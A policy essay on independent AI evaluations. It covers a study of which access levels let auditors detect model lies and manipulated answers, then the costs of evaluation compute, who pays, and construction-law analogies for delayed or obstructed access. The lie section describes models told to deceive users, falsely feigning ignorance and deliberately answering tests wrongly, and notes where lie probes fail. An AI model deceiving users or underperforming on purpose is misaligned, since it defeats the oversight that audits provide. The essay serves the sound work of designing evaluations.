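AUROC measures how well a detector separates two groups, such as lies and honest replies. It is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen lie a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest reply. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. AUROC does not give the number of false alarms, which also depends on how common lies are and the score at which the detector flags a reply.

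### Fairness and manipulated answers

Suppose a lender's model approves 60 per cent of applicants in one group and 45 per cent in another, a gap of 0.15. In the fairness task, seeing inside the model reduced the average error in estimating such gaps by only 0.01 to 0.03. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries, and more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 if the probe was fairly large. The gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the evaluator mostly needs enough outputs to estimate it.

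The manipulation task gave very different results. In this task, a simulated developer hid the model's answer to one query by reporting its answer to a similar query with the opposite result. A lender, for example, might hide a refusal by reporting the approval of a similar applicant.

With only the final answers, the probe did no better than chance, however many queries it had and however large it was, because an approval looks the same whichever applicant it belongs to. Adding the model's raw score raised AUROC by 0.08 on average. The hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06 and the one nearest the input another 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. These gains bring the average to only about 0.69, although that includes probes trained on a single query per model. More queries helped up to about 100 per model.

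The probe also needed more access when the developer cheated more carefully. In the main experiment, the substitute answer had a similar confidence to the real one. Without this precaution, the raw score was enough to detect the cheating almost perfectly. An evaluator that prepares only for careless cheating may therefore ask for too little access.

### Lies

For the lie task, the researchers used recorded conversations in which a user asked whether a simple factual statement was true. The system prompt told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive the user. The probe had access to the question and the reply but not the system prompt.

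| Average AUROC over four models, largest probe | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

With 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, the probe ranked about 10 pairs in 100 wrongly. With one hidden layer, it ranked 8 in 100 wrongly using 100 transcripts and 2 in 100 using 3,000. Each further layer raised the share of pairs ranked correctly by an average of one percentage point or less. With 3,000 transcripts, making the probe 25 times larger raised that share by at most 3.5 percentage points.

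The score of 0.90 relies on word probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each word of its reply. The score using only the reply text was 0.86. Developers can leave these probabilities out of an API, so a schedule that provides for black-box access should specify whether that access includes them.

The results differ widely between models, which the averages don't show. For Qwen, one hidden layer with 100 transcripts scored 0.98, compared with 0.88 for 3,000 transcripts without hidden layers. For Gemma, both combinations scored 0.93. For Mistral, the 3,000 transcripts without hidden layers scored higher, at 0.88 against 0.85. More data could therefore replace access to internals for some models but not for others, and an evaluator may not know in advance which kind it is testing.

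The probes' average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lie they had not trained on, even with full access and all the data. In one case, a user announced a harmful purpose and the model falsely denied knowing the answer to a dangerous question. In another, the model deliberately chose a different answer in a multiple-choice test. On the multiple-choice lies, the probes for Llama and Mistral fell to about chance, and they did better with word probabilities alone than with all the hidden layers.

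Adding transcripts of familiar lies also slightly reduced the average score on unfamiliar ones when the probe had access to hidden layers. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes may partly have learned to recognise an instruction to lie, which would not help them detect lies that arise in other ways. A client could pay for thousands of transcripts and get a detector that scores 0.99 but misses the lies the client cares about. The money would be better spent on transcripts from a wider variety of situations.

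### Limits of the study

None of the three tasks was a real audit. The researchers had every level of access and knew the correct answers, whereas a real evaluator has to work out which replies are lies. Two tasks used tiny classifiers with five inputs and artificial data, so their results may not hold for language models. The lie task did use language models, but only older ones that anyone can download, and it covered only one audit question.

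A better method might also achieve more with the same resources, so the scores are a lower bound on what an evaluator could achieve. The study did not vary the length of the audit or access to training data, internal documents or staff.

A client should not copy the numbers into a contract, because 3,000 transcripts, for example, may not always be enough. The broader finding, that the most useful resource depends on the question, is easier to trust because each case has an obvious explanation. A regulator could repeat the experiment on open models for the questions it asks most often and use the results to draft its schedules.

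### Fitting the schedule to the audit question

| Audit question | What the schedule should secure | What the developer might trade |
|---|---|---|
| Does a lending system treat groups differently? | Many queries, and enough computing power to analyse the answers | More queries in return for keeping the internals private |
| Is the developer reporting the model's real answers? | Internals, including layers near the input | Nothing, because more queries do not replace access |
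| Does the model lie to users? | At least one hidden layer, and examples of many kinds of lie | More transcripts instead of internals, if a trial shows that this works for the model |

This approach could reduce what the developer has to reveal. If one layer near the output is enough, the evaluator doesn't need to see the others. But a developer that could choose the substitute would offer whatever revealed least. The evaluator should decide whether a substitute still lets it answer the question, and the client should approve the substitute.

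A short trial could settle many disputes about access. The developer might give the evaluator access to one hidden layer for 100 transcripts, in a secure room, for two days. If the layer made little difference, the evaluator could continue with more transcripts and no internals. If it made a big difference, the developer would have to keep providing it.

Having plenty of one resource does not always make up for lacking another. METR had about $400,000 of free credits for its investigation at OpenAI, but Goyal and colleagues point out that it could not query the main model involved in the attack.

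### What 15 billion tokens would cost

Computing power is probably the easiest part of attendance to price. Suppose an evaluator is testing how well an AI agent can carry out cyberattacks. The agent attempts each of 500 tasks 10 times in each of 3 setups (different combinations of tools and instructions), for a total of 15,000 runs. If each run uses 1 million tokens, the evaluation needs 15 billion tokens.

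| Speed limit | Time needed | Cost at $10 per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million tokens a minute | About 5 days | $150,000 |
| 200,000 tokens a minute | About 52 days | $150,000 |

At the lower limit of 200,000 tokens a minute, the tests alone would take longer than the six weeks in the sample schedule. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), written for developers of general-purpose AI, suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. In that time, the evaluator could finish only about half the runs, even if they continued through the weekends, and would have no time left to study the results.

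Running fewer attempts would save time and money, but it could hide a dangerous ability. If an agent has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding at a task on each attempt, an evaluator who runs one attempt will miss the ability 90 per cent of the time. With ten attempts, the figure falls to about 35 per cent, and with 30 to about 4 per cent. An evaluator with too few tokens to run enough attempts may report in good faith that an agent cannot do something it sometimes can.

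Real evaluations have cost similar amounts. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) describes the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents that cost about $40,000 for 21,730 runs. Running everything eight times, for more reliable results, would have cost about $320,000.

The leaderboard's runs cost less than $2 each on average, compared with $10 in the example, but prices vary widely between models. Hugging Face quotes $0.10 per million input tokens for Gemini 2.0 Flash and $75 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 4.1, both older models. 15 billion tokens would cost $1,500 at the first price and more than $1.1 million at the second.

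An evaluator can often use fewer tasks for simple question-and-answer tests, as a developer might argue. Researchers have reduced the computing needed for these tests by a factor of 100 to 200 and still ranked models in nearly the same order. For agents, choosing tasks of medium difficulty reduces it only by a factor of 2 to 3.5, which would still leave 4.3 to 7.5 billion tokens in the example. It would also remove the hardest tasks, which have little effect on a ranking but may matter most for safety, since even one success could be a warning.

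Reading the results costs extra. If each transcript is 100,000 tokens long, reading all 15,000 once with an AI model takes 1.5 billion tokens. The evaluator should preferably buy these tokens from a different company and include their cost in its own budget.

Access to internals can be much cheaper than this. Goyal and colleagues recorded the hidden layers for about 20,800 short transcripts in 2.4 GPU-hours, or hours of work by one AI chip. This would cost $6 at the $2.50 an hour that Hugging Face assumes for a more powerful chip. The cost would be higher for a frontier model and long agent runs, but developers' main objection to sharing internals is the risk to their secrets. A developer that offers extra agent runs instead is paying to protect those secrets. At $10 a run, going from 100 runs to 3,000 would cost $29,000.

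### Three ways to pay for the support

Someone has to pay for these tokens in addition to the evaluator's fee. Who pays affects how much testing takes place, because the payer has a reason to limit it. In the table below, the developer charges customers $10 per million tokens and spends $4 producing them. Both figures are invented.

| Arrangement | What the developer receives for 15 billion tokens | Main advantage | Main drawback |
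|---|---|---|---|
| Developer pays, as a cost of market access | Nothing; it bears a cost of $60,000 | The client's budget does not limit testing | The evaluator has little reason to economise |
| Client pays cost price | $60,000 | The client keeps an eye on use | Only the developer knows its true costs |
| Priced allowance in the purchase contract | The rate it bid, for example $90,000 at $6 per million | Competition keeps the rate down | It works only if developers are bidding against each other |

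A regulator can make the developer pay for the evaluator's support as a condition of selling in its market. The European Commission's July 2026 regulation lets the Commission demand a minimum speed of access, but has no rule on who pays for the computing power. The developer would probably pay, since it has to provide the access.

A cost of $60,000 is about 0.001 per cent of revenue for a developer that earns $5 billion a year, but 1.2 per cent for one that earns $5 million. A regulator could help small developers pay without reducing the tests.

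Developers could reasonably object to wasteful testing. Hugging Face cites a comparison in which one agent cost $1,577 to test and completed 40 per cent of its web tasks, while another, using a different model and setup, cost $171 and completed 42 per cent. A regulator should therefore cap the number of tokens and ask the evaluator to justify its choice of setups.

**The client pays cost price.** The developer then breaks even and has less reason to complain about the number of tests. But it could exaggerate its costs. If its chips are fully booked, it could also argue that every token for the evaluator is one it can't sell, so the true cost is $150,000. The client could avoid most of this argument by agreeing in advance to pay a fixed share of the public price, such as 40 per cent. A bigger problem is that a client with a small budget may order too few tests.

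**A priced allowance** would work like special attendance in construction, with each bidder pricing a listed quantity. A buyer of AI could list 15 billion tokens, supplied at a minimum of 2 million a minute. If the winning developer bids $6 per million tokens, the allowance is $90,000. The buyer then pays for what the evaluator uses, so 12 billion tokens would cost $72,000 and 18 billion would cost $108,000. A developer that quotes a very high rate to discourage testing makes its whole bid less competitive.

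The allowance suits a buyer best, as long as the buyer includes the cost of the evaluation when comparing bids. A regulator has no bids to compare, but it could borrow FIDIC's distinction between foreseeable and unforeseeable costs. The developer would pay for the quantity in the original order, and the regulator would pay cost price for anything well beyond that quantity, perhaps more than 20 per cent over it. This would give the regulator a reason to estimate carefully, and the developer could not use an unexpected bill as an excuse to stop.

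### Free credits as a favour and as a legal duty

An evaluator can run the same tests with $150,000 of free credits whether the developer gives them voluntarily or is legally required to. But if the credits are voluntary, the developer can respond to a harsh report by offering fewer next time, taking a month to approve them or offering none, and the evaluator knows this while writing the report.

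Developers have not always provided access reliably when it was left up to them. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* found that companies' practices at the time of GPT-4 and Llama 2 were inconsistent, opaque and burdensome. Some researchers had to either wait for an unresponsive access programme or risk losing their accounts by testing without approval.

A legal duty on the developer would fix the amount of access, data and compute before anyone knew the results, and strict and lenient evaluators would get the same amount. If the developer supplied too little, the client could enforce the duty, and the evaluator would not have to ask for more as a favour.

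The EU's code is somewhere between the two. Developers that sign it commit to giving outside evaluators "adequate free access" to their most capable models on the market, including versions with the fewest safeguards. For full evaluations, they commit to providing engineering support and enough computing power for long runs, simultaneous runs and repeats. Exceptions include models that are no riskier than one already assessed as safe.

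These commitments are much more specific than a general promise to cooperate, but the code does not specify a number of tokens. The code is also voluntary. A statement by the drafting chairs in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* describes it as a tool that developers can use to comply with the AI Act. The developer still chooses the evaluators, although it must publish its criteria for selecting those who get free access.

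The *Code of Practice for GPAI* requires signatories to give the EU's AI Office a description of the access and resources their evaluators received, or to have the evaluators provide it. The office could therefore notice if a developer gave evaluators too little. The code also prohibits legal or technical retaliation against evaluators that test models after release and follow certain rules. It is unclear whether giving an evaluator less access or fewer resources for its next evaluation would count as retaliation.

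Even credits required by law could become a hidden payment if the evaluator could spend them on other projects. The client should therefore hold the account, limit it to the evaluation and cancel any unused credits at the end. If the client has to replace the evaluator halfway through, it can give the remaining credits to the new one without asking the developer.

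## Late or obstructed access, and who bears the risk

An attendance schedule sets out what the developer must provide and when, but somebody still has to bear the cost if an item arrives late or the evaluator drops out. British courts dealt with similar problems over nominated subcontractors in the 1970s and 1980s. Nomination left clients with risks they disliked, and few still used it when the main British building contracts dropped it in 2005.

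### Bickerton and Percy Bilton

In *North West Metropolitan Regional Hospital Board v Bickerton* (1970), a hospital board nominated a firm called Speediwarm to install heating. Speediwarm went into liquidation before starting on site. Bickerton, the main contractor, asked the board to nominate another firm, but the board refused. Bickerton then did the work itself, without giving up its legal rights. The work cost far more than Speediwarm had quoted, but the board would pay only Speediwarm's price.

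The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, sided with Bickerton. The contract reserved the heating for a nominated firm, so Bickerton had neither the right nor the duty to install it. The court held that the board had to nominate a replacement for Speediwarm, because nobody could finish the job otherwise. Since the board had not done so, it owed Bickerton a reasonable price for the work.

*Percy Bilton v Greater London Council* (1982) concerned who bears the risk of delay when a nominated subcontractor drops out. The council had nominated Lowdells for the mechanical services on a large housing project, and Lowdells left partway through. Its departure caused some delay, and the council caused more by taking months to name a replacement. The council accepted responsibility for the delay it had caused. Bilton, the main contractor, argued that the council was also responsible for the delay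 from Lowdells' departure, because only the council could nominate another firm. The House of Lords disagreed, so Bilton had to pay damages for that part of the delay.

*Nominated Sub Contractors* (Jones 2023, first presented in 1985) quotes Lord Fraser, who thought it unreasonable to make the council guarantee that Lowdells would stay, particularly as the council had "no direct contractual relationship" with the firm and no control over it. This reasoning does not apply to an AI client that contracts directly with the evaluator. The client chooses the evaluator, instructs it and can sue it if it leaves, so the client should bear the whole of the resulting delay.

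Neither case set a rule for all contracts. Jones explains that in 1985 the High Court of Australia declined to apply *Bickerton* to a contract that made the main contractor responsible for defects in nominated work. Lord Reid, one of the judges in *Bickerton*, complained that the British form was "so confused and obscure" that he needed a long chain of reasoning to interpret it. An AI client should therefore agree in advance who will replace a failed evaluator, how quickly and at whose expense.

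### Why British contracts dropped nomination

The Joint Contracts Tribunal (JCT), an industry body, publishes standard building contracts that are among the most widely used in Britain. Under its 1998 form, a main contractor got extra time if a nominated firm was late, so the client could not claim damages for that delay. An article in the trade magazine Building, written while this form was in use, lists other risks the client carried, including the nominated firm's insolvency and faulty design. The main contractor was essentially responsible only for hidden defects in workmanship, and the article questions why a client should pay a mark-up for that alone. According to the article, many clients and their advisers also could not fill in the paperwork properly.

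The JCT left nomination out of its 2005 contracts. *JCT building contracts* (Taylor, 2008) attributes this to lack of use. The new forms still let clients list named subcontractors (Needham-Laing, 2005, *Mastering Contracts*). Nomination remains common on international projects, according to Designing Buildings Wiki's *Nomination in construction contracts*.

Some British clients tried to choose the specialist without bearing the risk by telling the main contractor which firm to hire but classifying it as a domestic subcontractor. The construction lawyer Cobb warns that this label may not protect them. In *St Modwen v Bowmer & Kirkland* (1996), the client's team picked specialists and instructed the contractor to place orders with them, and the tribunal treated the firms as effectively nominated.

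A regulator or buyer that chooses an AI evaluator should likewise expect to bear the risk of the evaluator's delay or failure, because it would be unfair to put that risk on a developer that had no say in the choice. The developer should bear the risk of poor attendance, such as late or obstructed access, because it controls the access and only it can fix the problem.

### Delay by the client's direct contractors

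Standard contracts already divide the risk in roughly this way when a client brings its own contractor onto a site. FIDIC's (2023) slides on its standard forms list delay by the client's "other contractors on the Site" among the grounds for giving the main contractor more time. Under NEC4, another standard form, the main contractor can claim time and money if the client or others do not keep to the times in the agreed programme. But King warns in *NEC Accepted Programmes* that a contractor can lose this right by leaving the relevant dates out of the programme. An AI attendance schedule needs a date for every item for the same reason.

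English law also has a general rule, called the prevention principle, that someone who stops another party from meeting a deadline cannot then enforce it. According to the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys, if a client causes a critical delay and the contract has no provision for it, the contractor only has to finish within a reasonable time, and the client cannot claim the fixed damages for lateness.

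In an AI evaluation, the principle would mostly protect the evaluator and the client. A developer that gave access 11 days late should not be able to declare the review period over on day 30.

Extra time helps a builder, who avoids damages, but it hurts an AI developer that is waiting to release a model. A client should therefore give its evaluator more time only for a good reason.

### Four causes of a late report

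| Cause | Example | Who should bear the risk | What should happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow access | The evaluator's accounts do not work until day 12 | Developer | The review ends later by the number of days lost |
| Slow evaluator | The lead tester falls ill and nobody takes over | Client, which may have a claim against the evaluator | The client finds more staff or accepts fewer tests |
| Changed model | The developer retrains the model on day 15 | Developer | The evaluator repeats the affected tests at the developer's expense |
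| Widened scope | The client adds tests for biological risks | Client | The client pays for the extra work and sets a new date |

If the client adds tests to the evaluation's scope because the developer concealed a known problem, the developer should bear the cost and the delay.

A late item doesn't always delay the report. If training records arrive three days late but the testers have plenty of other work, the review may still finish on time. The law firm Gowling WLG explains that under FIDIC, a contractor that wants more time must use records from the time to prove that the event delayed completion. It must also give notice within 28 days of becoming aware of the event, or it loses the claim.

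A 28-day notice period is far too long for a 30-day review, so an evaluator should report a problem within perhaps two working days. The penalty for late notice should also differ from the one in construction, because a builder that forgets to give notice mainly harms itself, whereas a shortened safety review could harm the public. The client could reduce the evaluator's fee but still extend the review to make up the lost testing time.

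The developer and the evaluator can also cause delay at the same time. For example, the developer's servers might fail during a week when the evaluator's main tester is away. In English construction law, a contractor whose delay overlaps with the client's usually gets extra time but no extra money, according to Mills & Reeve's *Contractor found responsible for all risks of concurrent delay* (2021). The parties can agree otherwise. In *North Midland v Cyden Homes*, as described by the law firm Kingsley Napley, the Court of Appeal upheld a clause that denied the contractor extra time for overlapping delays. The usual rule seems better for AI, with the evaluator getting more time and neither side getting compensation, because it preserves the testing without a long argument about blame.

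### A 30-day review with usable access on day 12

In this invented example, a regulator allows 30 days to review an unreleased model. The evaluator needs 20 days for testing, and another 10 to analyse the results and write the report. The developer supplies logins on day 1, but they connect to an old version of the model. The right version is not available until the morning of day 12, so the evaluator has lost 11 days.

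The effect depends on what has to happen before the developer may release the model.

| Rule | When the developer may release | Testing before then | Who can most easily abuse the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed deadline | After day 30 | 9 days | A developer that gives access late |
| Clock starts at usable access | After day 41 | 20 days | An evaluator or client that keeps finding fault with the access |
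| Release barred until the evaluator files its report | When the report arrives, on day 41 at the earliest | 20 days | A client or evaluator that delays the report |

With a fixed deadline, everyone knows when the evaluation will end, and a regulator cannot block a model it dislikes by prolonging the review. But every day of late access removes a day of testing. If the deadline is day 30 and the evaluator keeps the last ten days for analysis and writing, access on day 12 leaves nine days for testing, and access on day 21 leaves none. A buyer that wants the purchase to go through might not object to late access, since it would still get a short report on time.

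JCT contracts avoid this problem with a fixed deadline. If the client or its architect does not respond to a contractor's drawings within 14 days, the contractor can treat them as approved. As Needham-Laing explains, the 14 days start only when the drawings arrive, so a contractor gains nothing by sending them late.

**Starting the clock at usable access** applies the same idea to AI. In the example, the review starts on day 12, and the 11 lost days move its deadline from day 30 to day 41. This matches how English courts extend construction deadlines. In *Carillion Construction Ltd v Emcor Engineering Services Ltd & Anor* (2017), the Court of Appeal held that extra time under the subcontract ran continuously from the old completion date. It also noted that, in the earlier cases, the length of the extension had matched the delay the event actually caused.

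The evaluator and developer could easily disagree over the word "usable". An evaluator that has fallen behind could claim that a minor fault made testing impossible, while a developer could insist that a barely working connection was good enough. A handover test would prevent many such arguments. On the first day, every tester logs in, sends 500 sample requests at the promised speed and opens each document on the schedule. The evaluator then has two working days to list any faults. If it lists none, its time for testing runs from the handover.

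NEC4 treats silence similarly. King explains that if the client's project manager does not respond to a proposed programme within two weeks, the contractor can send a notice, and another week of silence then counts as acceptance.

This rule is much less effective when a model is already on sale. Its developer gains nothing from starting the review period and may prefer that the review never begins. For these models, the client also needs a firm date for access and a penalty for missing it.

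**Barring release until the evaluator files its report** gives the developer the strongest reason to cooperate. If the developer expects to earn $1 million a day from the model, giving access 11 days late costs it $11 million. But it loses the same amount if the evaluator is 11 days late, and a regulator is unlikely to compensate it. The delays at England's Building Safety Regulator show that this worry is realistic.

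A developer can abuse the bar too. It might press an evaluator to file a report quickly, or refuse access and wait for a short report saying that no testing was possible. If any report were enough to lift the bar, obstruction would be the fastest way to release the model. The client should therefore lift the bar only once the report covers the agreed tests.

A combination of these rules would work better than any one of them. The developer could not release the model until the evaluator had received 30 days of usable access. Days lost to poor access would not count, so the developer could not gain by delaying. If the report was still unfinished, the client could allow up to 10 more days, and would then have to make a decision based on the evidence it had. In the example, the client would have to decide by day 51 at the latest. It could still refuse approval, but it would have to give reasons.

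### Replacing an evaluator that fails

A replacement needs enough time to do the job. Gould describes *Rhuddlan v Fairclough* (1985), a dispute over a leisure complex. Gunite, a nominated firm, became insolvent and stopped work in September 1977, and the architect did not name a replacement until February 1978. The new firm could not finish by the main contractor's deadline, and its instructions left out the repair of Gunite's defective work. The Court of Appeal held that the main contractor could refuse the nomination for both reasons.

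Suppose the evaluator in the example leaks confidential data on day 25 and the client dismisses it. A replacement that started the next morning would have 16 days until day 41, and only six for testing if it needed 10 for the report. The client would have to set a new date and let the replacement repeat any earlier tests it did not trust, just as Gunite's replacement should have had instructions to repair the defects.

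The European Commission's July 2026 regulation sets no deadline for replacing an expert whose appointment the Commission ends, though a standing list of experts should make a replacement easier to find. Vetting a reserve evaluator at the start of each review would speed up replacement further.

The client should own the test scripts, results and logs, so that the replacement evaluator can use them. Following *Bickerton*, the client should also pay for any extra computing power the developer must supply for repeated tests. The main exception is when the developer causes the failure, for example by hiring the evaluator's lead tester halfway through. The developer should then bear the cost and the delay.

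### Access that works only on paper

A developer can provide everything on the schedule and still make the evaluation difficult. It might throttle the service by slowing the connection or limiting the number of requests. It might substitute a weaker model for the one it promised, or deliver 50,000 unsorted documents on day 25. Some of these things also happen by accident, especially when servers are busy.

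Throttling is fairly easy to measure. Suppose the schedule promises 1 million tokens a minute and the evaluator gets only 300,000 for a week. If the tests need the full speed, the evaluator completes about two days' work and loses nearly five days. Its own records of requests and response times would show this, and the client could add five days to the review.

A substituted model is harder to notice because its answers may look normal. To detect a substitution, the evaluator can run the same control tasks at the start, in the middle and at the end of the evaluation. If a model solves 124 of 200 tasks in the first week and 96 in the third, chance is unlikely to explain the drop. The developer would then have to show what had changed. The evaluator can also compare the results with the developer's published scores or, if the model is already on sale, with results from an ordinary customer's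 account.

A developer might recognise the control tasks, so the evaluator should mix them with other tests and change some of them each time. A substitute model could also perform equally well on the control tasks but differ on something more dangerous. For important evaluations, the evaluator should watch the developer calculate the hash of the weights and load that same file onto the test servers.

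The client can extend the review without proving bad faith. The evaluator loses as much time from an accidental server failure as from deliberate throttling, so the developer should bear the delay in both cases. Intent matters only when the client considers punishing the developer.

### Remedies for obstruction

Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine developers who intentionally or negligently fail to give access for an evaluation. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version of the law, shows that the July 2026 amendments postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028. They did not postpone Article 101, which has applied since 2 August 2026. Developers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to meet their obligations under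 the Act, and may argue that the Commission cannot fine them over those models before then.

A fine may deter obstruction, but it would come too late to save a 30-day review. Under its July 2026 regulation, the European Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply before it decides. The Commission can act faster by temporarily keeping a model off the market, but this requires initial evidence of an infringement and an urgent risk of serious damage. A refusal of access might provide the evidence, but the Commission might have to establish the risk without the tests that the refusal had prevented.

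**A qualified report.** The evaluator can state on the first page what it requested, what it received and which questions it could not answer. In the fixed-deadline example, it would disclose that it had nine of the 20 days it needed for testing. This costs almost nothing and needs no legal power beyond the right to publish. A developer could still advertise that its model had "completed an independent evaluation", so the client should require the developer to link to the full report whenever it mentions the evaluation.

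The client can draw an adverse inference, which means assuming that whatever the developer withheld would have counted against it. For example, if the developer withholds a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, the client could assume that the model has the dangerous abilities this version could have revealed. The assumption should cover only the question that the missing item would have helped to answer, and the developer should first have a chance to give a good reason or offer a substitute. A developer with a very dangerous model might still prefer an unfavourable assumption to proof of the danger.

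**Withholding approval or payment** is the most effective remedy for a client that has the power to do it, because the developer's costs grow every day until it cooperates. A regulator can refuse to approve a release if the law requires its approval, and a buyer can hold back part of the price.

A buyer can also agree on a fixed sum for each day of late access, as construction clients do for late completion. In *Carillion v Emcor*, a dispute over the Rolls Building court complex in London, the main contractor had agreed to pay £86,000 for each week of delay to the courtrooms. An AI buyer might set £5,000 a day, so a developer that gave access 11 days late would owe £55,000. The buyer would not have to prove a loss, but English courts will not enforce a sum out of all proportion to the buyer's interest in timely access.

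### A fast, neutral decision-maker

Most of these remedies depend on someone deciding who caused the delay. A regulator could decide this itself, but because it chose the evaluator, it might be reluctant to admit that the evaluator was slow. Courts are independent but would rarely reach a decision within a 30-day review.

British construction has a faster procedure called adjudication. Under a 1996 law, either party to most construction contracts can refer a dispute to an adjudicator at any time. The adjudicator normally has 28 days to decide, and the parties must comply unless a court, an arbitrator or a later agreement changes the result. Gould calls this policy "pay now, argue later". In one case he discusses, clients who had withheld money without proper notice had to pay the certified sum first and dispute it afterwards.

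An AI version would need to be much quicker. The client could appoint an adjudicator before the review begins, from a list that neither the developer nor the evaluator controls. If the evaluator complained on day 5, the developer could reply on day 6 and the adjudicator could decide on day 8. The adjudicator would settle practical questions, such as whether access was usable, who caused each lost day and whether an extra request was reasonable. The evaluator and the client would still judge the model's safety.

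"Access now, argue later" is riskier than "pay now, argue later", because a developer can recover money but can't undo the disclosure of a trade secret. For the most sensitive items, the adjudicator could order that the evaluator inspect them in a secure room while the developer appeals. For ordinary items, such as a faster connection or a missing document, the developer should comply at once.

The adjudicator should also be able to hear several complaints together. According to Mondaq's *The JCT 2005 Standard Forms of Construction Contract* (2006), the statutory procedure the JCT adopted in 2005 seems to allow only one dispute at a time. Under that rule, a developer that caused ten small problems could force the evaluator to go through ten separate cases.
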